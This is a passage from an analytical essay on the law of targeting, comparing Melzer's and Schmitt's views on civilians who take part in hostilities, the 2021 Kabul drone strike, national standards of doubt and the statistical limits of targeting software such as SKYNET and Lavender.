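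Uniforms, distinctive signs or certain weapons may show that someone has this function, as may repeated participation in circumstances that suggest a standing role. A person loses the function by leaving the fighting for good. They can do this without announcing it, for example by moving away and returning to civilian life or by taking a permanent political post. If there is doubt about a person's membership or conduct, they are presumed to be protected.

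Applying these rules to one person may therefore require a record of his past conduct and a judgement about his role in an organisation, neither of which a single image contains.

### The critics' case

Schmitt praises the three criteria as a useful step forward. His general complaint is that Melzer repeatedly favours humanitarian protection over military needs, so states that fight wars will not accept his choices.

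Schmitt's clearest example is the cook. A cook in a regular army is a lawful target at any time, like any other soldier, but a cook in an insurgent group has no continuous combat function because he does not fight. The enemy therefore may not attack him directly, even if certain that he belongs to the group. Schmitt finds it perverse that people with no legal right to fight get more protection than soldiers who have one. He would treat everyone in an organised armed group as a member of its forces.

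Melzer favors the narrower test because affiliation with an insurgent group may depend on family, clan or coercion, so a test based on affiliation could make targets of many people who never fight. State soldiers, by contrast, have joined through a formal procedure and normally wear uniforms. Schmitt replies that membership is sometimes beyond doubt, for instance when an army has captured a membership list or finds someone in a remote insurgent camp. He argues that the existing presumption of civilian status already covers the doubtful cases. He adds that attackers usually strike groups or have little time, and can rarely tell what role each person plays.

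Schmitt seems to have the stronger argument on equal treatment where a group has camps and uniforms. His confidence about identification is less convincing for a group that lives among its relatives in a village. An autonomous weapon would make identification harder, because its profile for "member" would have to rely on proxies such as presence at a particular site. The broader category of membership may be simpler to label than a combat function, since nobody has to establish each person's role, but a profile based on place would also match a visiting doctor.

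Melzer and Schmitt also disagree about groups that fight in a war between states without belonging to either side. Melzer counts a group's members as part of a party's armed forces only if the group has at least a de facto relationship with that party to the conflict. Schmitt objects that many militias in Iraq after 2003 attacked American-led forces but had no wish to help the fallen government. He thinks it should matter whom a group is fighting against, not whom it is fighting for. Melzer answers that such a militia may be a party to a separate, non-international conflict, in which the enemy can lawfully attack its fighters anyway. Schmitt considers this reasoning too roundabout for soldiers to follow, though he concedes that it makes little practical difference.

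The experts were more deeply split over bomb-makers. They agreed that workers in an ammunition factory take no direct part in hostilities, but disagreed about insurgents who assemble improvised explosive devices. Melzer classes assembling and storing a bomb in a workshop as indirect participation, and planting and detonating it as direct. Schmitt objects that insurgents often build such bombs close to the fighting and use them soon afterwards. He compares the bomb-maker to a lookout who reports troops on a road. Both may be unaware of which attack they are helping, but someone will probably act on their contribution quickly and nearby. In Schmitt's view, assembling a bomb is therefore sometimes direct participation.

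Schmitt also criticises the one-step rule, which he says nobody proposed at the meetings. A civilian may report troop movements to an intelligence centre, whose analysts pass their assessment to planners, who order an attack days later. This takes several steps, but he has no doubt that the civilian's report was direct participation. He suspects that the phrase was a clumsy way of asking for a clear link. Melzer's exception for acts integral to a specific operation would cover many such reports, and also building a bomb for a particular planned ambush. Their disagreement about bombs is therefore limited to those built for stock. An annotator looking at a photograph of a workbench with wires and fertiliser could not tell whether the bomb was meant for stock or for a planned ambush.

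Another objection is that the threshold of harm leaves out acts that strengthen the enemy. Such acts can worry a commander as much as those that weaken his own troops, and Schmitt would count both. This would cover more suppliers and instructors, although the requirement of direct causation would still exclude the most distant of them.

Critics have paid particular attention to the time limits. *And for Such Time As* (Boothby, 2010) analyses how they apply to preparation, travel and the revolving door. Some experts at the meetings wanted direct participation to extend before and after an attack for as long as there was a causal link to it. On that view, a man who buys the components, builds a bomb and later plants it takes a direct part from the first purchase, whereas the Guidance counts only the final steps.

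Schmitt objects to the revolving door partly on practical grounds. Insurgents strike by surprise or leave mines that explode after they have gone, so an army's best chance to attack them may come later, at their hideouts, when the Guidance has restored their protection. He also argues that a civilian who fights loses protection because he has chosen to join the conflict, not because he is dangerous at that moment. Schmitt would let the enemy attack such a person until he has clearly opted out, by an act of withdrawal or by "extended non-participation". If the enemy reasonably but wrongly believes that the civilian is still fighting, Schmitt thinks the civilian should bear the risk, since he had no right to fight.

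Melzer had already explained in 2009 why he rejected continuous loss of protection for civilians outside a group. Soldiers cannot reliably tell whether someone who is not fighting now has fought repeatedly before and intends to fight again, and attacks based on such guesses would kill people who had neither fought repeatedly nor planned to fight again. This objection is strong because Schmitt's allocation of risk, though it seems fair to a man who really did fight, does not protect a neighbour whom an informant has mistaken for him.

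The experts noted that troops responding to an attack seldom know much about the people in front of them and have to go by what those people are doing, whereas in a planned operation, an army with solid intelligence about someone's role in a group can also strike him while he is not fighting. An autonomous weapon that searches for a pattern of behaviour has roughly the same information as troops responding to an attack. It would need some link to an intelligence file before it could apply a test based on a person's role.

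The competing rules also require different defaults in such a file. Suppose an analyst records that a man with no ties to an armed group planted a mine on 3 May. Under the Guidance, the entry no longer justifies an attack once he has gone home and resumed his ordinary life. Under Schmitt's rule, it still does until he withdraws or stays out of the fighting for an "extended" period. The rule doesn't specify a number of days, so a programmer would have to choose one.

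Melzer and Schmitt disagree about voluntary human shields. Both accept that civilians who block a bridge that troops need to cross may be taking a direct part in hostilities. If civilians stand on the bridge to discourage an air strike, Melzer says that they keep their protection because the obstacle they create is legal, not physical. Schmitt answers that the attack fails either way, and that a legal obstacle can be more effective than an air-defence system. He would leave these civilians' deaths out of the proportionality assessment, though he does not want armies to aim at them. Melzer later defended the Guidance against Schmitt's criticism in an article. The outcome of this debate would determine which civilians should make a weapon stop if it is designed to do so whenever it detects civilians near a target.

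### The proposed duty of restraint

The ninth recommendation drew perhaps the fiercest criticism. Under it, the force used against people who have already lost their protection must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. Melzer's (2008) summary of the argument at the last meeting, in *Fifth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, is about 25 pages long.

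One group of experts held that soldiers may kill a civilian who takes part in fighting only if they cannot capture him. Another insisted that the law of war imposes no duty to capture. Their disagreement was limited, because nobody claimed that soldiers must take greater risks to spare an enemy's life, or that they may kill him where there is plainly no military need.

Schmitt argues that the existing rules already balance necessity and humanity, and that no state practice supports a further test. An attack is lawful if the target is lawful, the expected civilian harm is not excessive and the attacker has taken all feasible precautions, and an enemy who wants to live can surrender. Schmitt sees the duty to capture as a rule of human rights law that applies mainly in peacetime and in some situations of occupation, and thinks Melzer has brought it into the law of war under another name. Schmitt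 also thinks the recommendation was unnecessary, since it has no bearing on who is taking a direct part or for how long.

Melzer's premise is that a person's lack of protection from attack does not give others a right to kill them without further thought. He expects the principle to change little in large battles between organised forces, and to matter most where an army controls the area and is pursuing selected individuals in conditions close to ordinary policing.

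Most of the weapons discussed so far can only strike or hold fire. If Melzer is right, a munition sent to hunt individual fighters in a town the army already controls might break the law even when every person it identifies is a fighter, because a patrol could have arrested some of them at no greater risk. On Schmitt's view, the army may prefer to arrest them as a matter of policy, but the law does not require it. Better image recognition would not help, because it would not show what else the army could have done.

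### What national authorities have said

Several national authorities leave it to the person on the spot to judge whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. The British manual of 2004, which Schmitt quotes, calls direct participation "a question of fact". The US Navy's 2007 handbook for commanders requires an honest, case-by-case decision based on the civilian's behaviour, location, clothing and other information available at the time. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with that of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, which, as the title suggests, considers the circumstances as a whole.

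Such a standard may work well for a soldier, but it gives an annotator very little to apply. A classifier learns from labels that people assigned months earlier, so someone has to turn "all the circumstances" into labelling instructions before those circumstances arise. A camera can record behaviour, location and clothing, but the "other information" that may decide the case is the part most likely to be missing from the training data.

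The Israeli Supreme Court went into more detail in December 2006, in a case brought by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel over the policy of targeted killing. The government argued that the words "for such time" bound only states that had joined the protocol. The court rejected this, treated the limit as customary law and read it broadly. It classed independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, as Melzer's "belonging" test also implies for the law of international conflicts. But it held that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of attacks, with short rests between them, loses protection for the whole chain, because it regarded each rest as preparation for the next attack.

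For such a fighter, the court and the Guidance often reach the same result through different reasoning. The court still classes him as a civilian but extends the period in which he counts as participating. Melzer treats him as a member of an armed force if his group is a party to the conflict and he has a combat function. The court's wording is narrower than Schmitt's approach because it requires the person to commit a chain of hostile acts. A cook who belonged to the organisation but never joined an attack would apparently keep his protection.

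There is more agreement about ammunition drivers. The Israeli court considered it direct participation to drive ammunition to the place where fighters will use it. A year later, in Salim Hamdan's case, a US military commission took a similar view of driving two surface-to-air missiles close in time and place to ongoing combat. Both decisions fit Melzer's example of the delivery to the front.

### Four people under two standards

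The table compares how Melzer's and Schmitt's criteria apply to four people. Some of the entries for Schmitt follow from his general rules rather than from a case he discusses.

| Person | Melzer, for the ICRC | Schmitt |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-maker who assembles devices in a workshop | Keeps protection if he builds for stock. Loses it while building for a specific attack, or while planting a device. | May lose protection if fighters nearby will probably use the devices soon. A lawful target at any time if he belongs to an armed group. |
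| Ammunition driver | Loses protection when driving to an active firing position, but not when driving from a factory to a port. | Probably the same for a civilian. A lawful target at any time if he belongs to an armed group. |
| Lookout at an ambush | Loses protection during the operation and the journeys to and from it. Regains it afterwards, unless he has a continuous combat function. | Loses protection in the same way, but regains it only after he has clearly opted out. |
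| Cook in an armed group | Keeps protection unless he also takes a direct part in hostilities. | A lawful target at any time, like a cook in a regular army. |

The two standards give the same result for the lookout during the ambush and the driver at the front. They differ mostly on people who would appear on camera working, eating or at home.

### What disputed labels do to a classifier

To see how this disagreement would affect a weapon, suppose a test set contains 100 people about whom investigators have established every relevant fact. Of these, 60 are lawful targets under both standards and 15 are protected under both. The other 25, among them cooks, workshop bomb-makers and farmers at home between attacks, are lawful targets only under the broader standard.

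An army that accepts the broader standard labels 85 people as targets and trains software that reproduces its labels perfectly, so the software scores 100 per cent on the army's own test. An ally that accepts the narrower standard finds that 25 of those 85 people, or 29 per cent, are protected. If the ally trained perfect software on its own labels, that software would mark 60 people, and the first army would complain that it had missed 29 per cent of the lawful targets, even though neither program had made a technical error.

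The dispute could easily be mistaken for careless labelling. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 people without mistakes. One applies the broader standard and marks 85 as targets, while the other applies the narrower standard and marks 60. They agree on 75 people. Engineers often correct such figures for chance agreement. If the annotators labelled people at random at the same rates, they would agree in 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 57 per cent of cases. The corrected score, known as Cohen's kappa, is (0.75 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about 0.42, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A project manager might see that score and send both annotators for retraining, or delete the disputed examples. Even if the examples were deleted, the software would still give a score to each of the cooks on the battlefield.

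Mixing the two sets of labels creates another problem. If half the annotators follow each standard and each image goes to one annotator at random, about half the images of cooks will be labelled "target". Software that recognises cooks reliably will learn to give them a score of about 0.5. The weapon would attack them at a decision threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.6. There is no factual uncertainty about the cooks in this example, so the officer who sets the threshold is deciding a legal dispute about whether they may be attacked. The officer may think the choice is only about how much factual uncertainty to accept, a matter on which national rules also differ.

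The stricter threshold of 0.95 from the earlier example would protect these cooks, but only because the annotators were evenly divided. If 97 per cent of them followed the broader standard, the cooks would score about 0.97 and the weapon would attack them. To avoid this, an army could ask annotators to record the facts separately, such as a person's role, his ties to a group and the date of his last known hostile act. Its lawyers would then write the rule that turns those facts into a target category, and an ally could apply its own rule to the same records. Much of that information would have to come from intelligence files, because annotators could not see it in the images.

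## The 2021 Kabul drone strike and how sure an attacker must be

Intelligence about a person's contacts and movements can mislead an army as badly as a photograph can. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours and then fired a missile at it from a drone. They thought the driver was about to attack the airport for ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer at an American aid group, who was on his way home from work. The missile killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

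The drone was not an autonomous weapon, since people chose the target and decided to fire. They also had much of the context that critics of autonomous weapons say machines lack, including intercepted communications, reports from human sources and most of a day to watch the car.

### Eight hours of surveillance

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and at least 170 Afghans at an airport gate. According to the timeline that U.S. Central Command (2021) gave reporters, commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Some of the reports conflicted, but they repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla. Others pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using. On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones were available to watch the compound. At 8:52 a white Corolla pulled up, and two men got out, took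 a bag from a third and drove off.

The drones followed the car to two offices and then as it made a series of drop-offs. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. The strike team fired two minutes later, while the car was stationary.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the same day from interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives and from his office's security camera footage. The military's reasoning became public later. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, drew on 66 pages of Central Command's inquiry, which the Times had obtained through a lawsuit. The table compares the two accounts.

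| What the drones showed | How analysts read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped at the compound and the men collected a bag. | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi picked up a laptop at his boss's home. |
| Men loaded the boot with care. | Explosives, judging by the "careful handling and size" of a package | According to his colleagues, the car carried only laptops and containers of water, which Ahmadi was taking home because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped. |
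| The car took a winding route with many stops. | An attempt to avoid security cameras | Ahmadi drove colleagues to work, to a police station and home. |
| A man shut the gate and someone ran across the courtyard. | Accomplices at a staging post | Ahmadi's relatives were coming out to meet him. |

Some of the intelligence was roughly right, since ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport the next day from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound. But the reports described a type of car, and Khan told Yellowstone Public Radio (2022) that the Corolla is extremely common. In Sari's terms, the team failed at individuation because it never established that this Corolla was the one in the reports.

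The analysts wrote that Ahmadi's route was "consistent with" ISIS-K's instructions to its members. It was also consistent with giving colleagues a lift. An observation is evidence of an attack only to the extent that attackers would produce it more often than other people. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 of the cars that might have stopped at the compound was carrying a bomb, that attackers always load their cars carefully, and that half of other drivers do too. Careful loading then doubles the odds of a bomb from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. Two more independent clues of the same strength, such as an odd route and a quickly shut gate, would raise the odds to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7 per cent. Eight hours of video can supply dozens of observations consistent with an attack without making one likely.

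The team was also wrong about who else was in the courtyard. The drone's operator scanned it quickly, saw one man and concluded that the strike would not kill any civilians. Officials noted that trees and an overhang had limited the view, according to passages from the military file that Airwars (2023) published. A CIA drone was also following the car, and Khan reports that it picked up children, possibly inside the car, moments before impact. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

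A large fireball after the impact seemed to confirm that the car had held explosives. Central Command eventually judged that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that the strike had killed three children, yet officials kept saying for almost three weeks that it had hit an Islamic State target. Anyone who built a training set from the military's public account during that time would have labelled the strike on Ahmadi's Corolla as correct.

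### The inspector general's findings

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved in the strike. His full report is secret, but a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), is public. Said concluded that those involved had genuinely believed they were facing an imminent threat. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret evidence to support an existing belief. Once the team had connected the car with ISIS-K, it interpreted each ordinary errand as part of the plot.

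According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He described the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown". A mistaken attack on civilians can be lawful because, as Sari explains, the duty to verify a target is a duty of conduct. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify the target has complied with that duty, even if the conclusion is wrong.

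Said's sworn interviews are good evidence that the team was honest. They are weaker evidence that it did everything feasible, which depends on questions the public summary does not discuss, such as whether the team could have used the CIA's video. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "razor thin".

Said also warned against generalising from a "very unique" strike in a compressed time frame, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions that warning. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, has found similar errors in the US military's files on Iraq and Syria. In Ramadi in 2015, observers mistook a child for "an unknown heavy object" that someone was dragging. In Raqqa in 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours, thought they saw weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians.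 These cases suggest that such errors are not limited to the panic of one week in Kabul, though files about civilian deaths cannot show how often analysts identify targets correctly.

Software without access to the morning's reports would not have been biased by them towards finding a bomb. But no sensor on the drone could measure what was in the containers, and if analysts like these had labelled the training footage, the software might have learned to use careful loading as a sign of an attacker. The strike is strong evidence against the idea that human judgment reliably prevents such mistakes, but it gives little reason to think that a machine would have judged better.

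### National standards of doubt

The presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I applies "in case of doubt", but the treaty does not define how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, trace the gap to the conference that drafted the treaty in the 1970s. Belgium and Britain proposed ending the presumption once there were "reasonable grounds" to expect a hostile act from the person. The delegates rejected this proposal and did not agree on another test.

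The ICRC's 1987 commentary sets the most demanding standard, requiring planners to call for more information if they have even "slight doubt". Sari reports that lawyers widely reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Read literally, though, the commentary requires only that planners seek more information, so they could comply and still attack with some doubt remaining.

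National manuals set lower or vaguer standards. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief, which rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". The Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment on targeted killing called for "well based" information, which is no more precise. Only the Norwegian test translates directly into a number, a probability above 0.5, while "reasonable certainty" could mean 0.8 or 0.95.

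The American position has changed since the Kabul strike. The Department of Defense's 2015 Law of War Manual stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) quotes this passage. In July 2023 the department reversed its position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A new section of the manual lists precautions for verifying targets, beginning with a review of how accurate and reliable the information is.

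In Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a lawyer who had advised on strikes objected that some doubt almost always remains and that the manual does not specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption. That is true, but the older good-faith standard did not specify a level of certainty either. The revision at least gives software designers a default, because any object that the software cannot classify must count as civilian.

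Armies often adopt stricter standards as policy. US ground troops in Iraq and Afghanistan needed "positive identification", which their rules defined as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. From 2013, American counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Schmitt and Schauss regard both standards as policies that go beyond what the law requires.

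A different standard from this list probably would not have saved Ahmadi. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said that the strike team had reached "reasonable certainty", which would satisfy France and Spain and easily satisfy Norway. All these standards concern how strongly an attacker believes something, and the team's mistake was to believe strongly on weak evidence. A stricter standard would have helped only if it had led someone to look for new evidence, such as who worked at the office where the car spent much of the day.

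### A threshold that varies with the stakes

Schmitt, the critic of the ICRC's guidance on civilians who fight, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, think it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty. They argue that the amount of doubt an attacker may accept rises with the value of the target and falls with the harm an error would do. The rule of proportionality already involves a similar comparison. Sari also favours a variable standard, and Melzer's guidance for the ICRC makes the required certainty depend partly on urgency and on the harm a wrong decision would cause.

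Schmitt and Schauss express the comparison as a formula, under which an attack is justified if its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to civilians from a mistaken identification. The expected benefit is the value of the effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. That probability is the product of the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon destroys the target, and the strength of the link between destroying the target and achieving the effect. The expected harm is the harm to civilians if the identification is wrong, multiplied by the chance of such an error and the chance that the weapon causes the harm.

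A simpler version has the same form as the software threshold in the first section. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the benefit of a correct strike and C the harm of a mistaken one. If the weapon is equally likely to hit in either case, and destroying a lawful target always brings the full benefit, striking is worthwhile when p is above

p* = C/(B + C).

If C is nine times B, p* is 0.9. If C stays the same but the target is a commander worth nine times as much as an ordinary fighter, p* falls to 0.5, the Norwegian standard. If killing the ordinary fighter has only an even chance of achieving anything, because the group may replace him at once, the expected benefit halves and p* rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

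The formula is a model, not a rule of law. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying theirs mechanically, because nobody can measure the value of an attack precisely. They intend it as a way of thinking about a decision that commanders already make by instinct.

Even as a way of thinking, the model has a serious weakness, because its threshold has no lower limit. The bomb at the airport gate had killed at least 183 people, and the strike team thought there were two men at the car. If one counts only lives and assumes that the strike was certain to prevent a similar bombing, B is 183, C is 2 and p* is about 0.01. The model would then permit an attack on a car that was 99 per cent likely to be innocent, which is hard to reconcile with any presumption of civilian status.

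The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss discuss, avoids this result by requiring at minimum a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, supported by evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against it. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply as the target's value falls, because Haque considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. Geoffrey Corn prefers fixed steps borrowed from American rules on police searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack regular enemy troops and their equipment, while attacking a civilian taking part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence. Corn's steps would be easier to write into software than a threshold that someone has to recalculate for each target.

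The model also covers only striking and not striking, although an attacker can often wait and learn more. One person interviewed by investigators said that by the time Ahmadi reached home, new intelligence indicated that ISIS-K had put off the airport attack until the next day. The team fired anyway, partly because it feared losing the car. But an attacker has a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, so it must consider waiting, despite such risks, before asking whether p is high enough.

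Fear can distort both how certain attackers need to be and how certain they think they are. The reports that made a second bombing seem imminent raised the apparent benefit of a strike, so the team needed less certainty to justify one. Those reports also made the driver look guilty, so the team felt more certain about him.

### What a software score means

A classifier's score can be used directly as p only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the cases it scores at about 0.9 really belong to the category, and likewise for other scores. Training does not guarantee this, and modern neural networks are often overconfident. To check calibration, engineers group test cases with known answers by score. If 1,000 people scored about 0.9 and only 700 of them were fighters, a score of 0.9 from this program means a probability of about 0.7, so a commander who requires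 a probability of 0.9 should not accept that score.

This check depends on knowing the right answers. In Kabul, the facts came out because reporters could visit Ahmadi's home and office. After a strike in a remote valley, the military's first account may never be corrected, and any mistakes in it would then count as successes in the test data.

A calibrated score can also become wrong when the software is used in a new place. Suppose engineers calibrate it on footage in which half the men are fighters, and an army then uses it in a town where 2 per cent are. On the test footage, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a man is a fighter. The odds were even before the software analysed the image, so the image raises them ninefold. In the town the odds start at 2 to 98, and multiplying them by nine gives 18 to 98, a probability of about 16 per cent. The software still shows 0.9, and this error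 occurs even if fighters and civilians look exactly as they did in the test.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 men score 0.9 and 900 of them are fighters, so the score is calibrated overall. Of the 1,000, 800 are in desert camps, and 784 of those are fighters. The other 200 are in a town, and only 116 of those are fighters, so a man in the town has a 58 per cent probability of being a fighter. The attacker knows where the man is and cannot ignore it, because the duty of verification applies to the particular person about to be attacked. Any overall error rate can hide similar differences, including the 10 per cent that journalists reported for Lavender, an Israeli program that scores people as suspected militants.

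In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines an autonomous weapon that correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If engineers tested it on 990 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it would make about 11 errors and score nearly 99 per cent overall, but that score would be almost useless for judging the danger to a bus.

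Trumbull thinks a commander could still use the weapon lawfully by sending it out at night, when buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. The software would be no more reliable with buses, but the weapon would be much less likely to encounter one with children on board. These precautions work because school buses run at regular hours and park in known places. It would be much harder to set such limits to protect a man like Ahmadi, who spent the day driving through the city and parked at home.

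## Scoring people as militants from phone data in SKYNET and Lavender

In Kabul, analysts misjudged one driver from a day of video. The US National Security Agency (NSA), with its SKYNET program, and the Israeli army, with Lavender, used phone records and other surveillance data to assess whether millions of people were militants. Both programs are decision-support systems, so people decide whether to attack. Human Rights Watch (2024), which has long campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, accepts that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons.

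SKYNET and Lavender gave people numerical scores for membership in an armed group. The Red Cross test for membership is whether a person has a continuous combat function. This depends on the person's role over time, which a camera cannot capture. Phone records cover months or years, so they might seem a better proxy for that role than a photograph of someone with a rifle.

### Signature strikes

Before SKYNET or Lavender became public, American drone crews were already attacking people for their behaviour without knowing their names. These "signature strikes" target people who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity, whereas "personality strikes" target known individuals. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, reports that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. His summary of the article, Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality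 of Signature Strikes* (2012), repeats a Reuters figure that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were prominent. The other 92 per cent may still have been lawful targets, since an ordinary fighter is as lawful a target as his commander, but the attackers probably did not know who most of them were.

The American government relied on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Heller argues that each strike must also comply with either the law of war or human rights law. Among the signatures, he finds that planning an attack or handling explosives can satisfy the law of war, because that conduct is itself evidence of fighting. Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity does not satisfy it. Nor does associating with known militants, since their brothers and doctors do that too. Other signatures, such as a group of armed men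 travelling towards the fighting, depend on further facts, including which side the men intend to join. Heller doubts that the United States would usually have that evidence before a strike.

Better sensors might help an attacker recognise explosives, but they would not make the signature "man of military age" pass the legal test. A drone's camera can already match that signature quite well.

Official records of such strikes may also have been unreliable. In Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012), Heller quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Heller treats this as a definition of who could be attacked, although the quoted passage is about counting the dead. Under this counting rule, if a strike killed ten men and intelligence later cleared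 one, the record would show nine combatants, even if some of the nine were civilians. Software tested against such records could therefore appear very accurate even if it had misidentified many of the dead.

### The data and the seven known couriers

For signature strikes, people wrote the description of a suspicious person. SKYNET's developers gave the software examples and let it work out the description.

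The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of NSA slides from June 2012 that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. It describes a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The search used phone metadata, which records when and where a phone connects to the network and which phones it contacts, but not what anyone says. It covered every "selector" (an identifier such as a phone number or SIM card) seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all. Because many people own more than one SIM, this is not a count of people, though press accounts often report it as one.

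The researchers counted how many different phone masts each selector had used and found that couriers travelled more than typical Pakistanis. A companion presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* deck on "behavior analytics", lists other signs, including phones that only receive calls, frequent changes of SIM or handset, frequent switching off, regular visits to places of interest, shared contacts and people who travel together. According to Ars Technica's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), the software used more than 80 such properties.

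The researchers had seven examples of known couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. They removed one pair, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the removed pair from a large random sample of Pakistani selectors. They repeated this for each pair, assuming that nobody in the random sample was a target.

Their simplest method averaged the couriers' features and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. A random forest worked much better. It builds many decision trees, each sorting phones by a series of questions, such as whether a phone has used more than a certain number of masts. A phone's score is the share of trees that class it as a courier's.

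The researchers also searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" to find more examples. They collected the mobile numbers in those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. The table gives the results at the threshold where the software missed half of the known couriers. The third column applies each false-alarm rate to all 55 million selectors, a calculation that is not in the slides.

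| Method and examples | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million selectors | Selectors in the top 100 that the NSA was already monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of known couriers | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 6 |

The slides present 0.18 per cent as a very low false-alarm rate, and for many purposes it is. The trouble is the size of the population. If π is the share of couriers in it, d the share of couriers that the software detects and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged selectors that really belong to couriers is

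πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The slides do not estimate how many couriers there were. If there were 100, a program that misses half of them would find 50, along with 99,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged selector in 2,000 would belong to a courier. At the lower false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent, about one in 90 would. For half of the flagged selectors to belong to couriers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.00009 per cent.

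Nothing in the slides suggests that the NSA planned to act on all 99,000. The researchers ranked the selectors and looked at the top 100. A random 100 would have included, on average, 0.13 selectors that the NSA was already monitoring. The best version of the software found six, a 46-fold improvement. That is encouraging for an agency deciding whose phone to examine next, but far too little to justify killing anyone. The NSA could monitor a phone without its owner being a courier, and it was not already monitoring the other 94.

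The error rates are also unreliable. With seven examples, a 50 per cent miss rate means the software found three or four. If it found four, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 18 and 90 per cent. If one courier owned two of the seven pairs, the test was easier than it looks, because the software already had data on his habits when it searched for his other phone. The researchers had also kept only those phone numbers from intelligence reports that travelled in the expected way, so those numbers partly reflected what the researchers already believed.

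### A journalist near the top of the list

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. Ars Technica called him the program's highest-rated target, but the slide compares his selector only with others that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, among which it scored highest.

The US government had already labelled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and put him on a watch list, according to The Intercept's original story, which Privacy SOS quotes. He has "absolutely" denied being a member. A reporter who covers militants may well travel the same roads as their couriers and talk to some of the same people, so one would expect software working as designed to give such a reporter a high score. The match would still have looked like a success when checked against the government's records.

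Even a correct match would not settle whether someone is a lawful target, because "courier" is not a category in the law of war. A man who carries orders for a particular ambush may be taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who carries letters between a leader and his family probably is not. The NSA may have had good reason to find both, since either could lead it to a leader, but their phone data could look the same.

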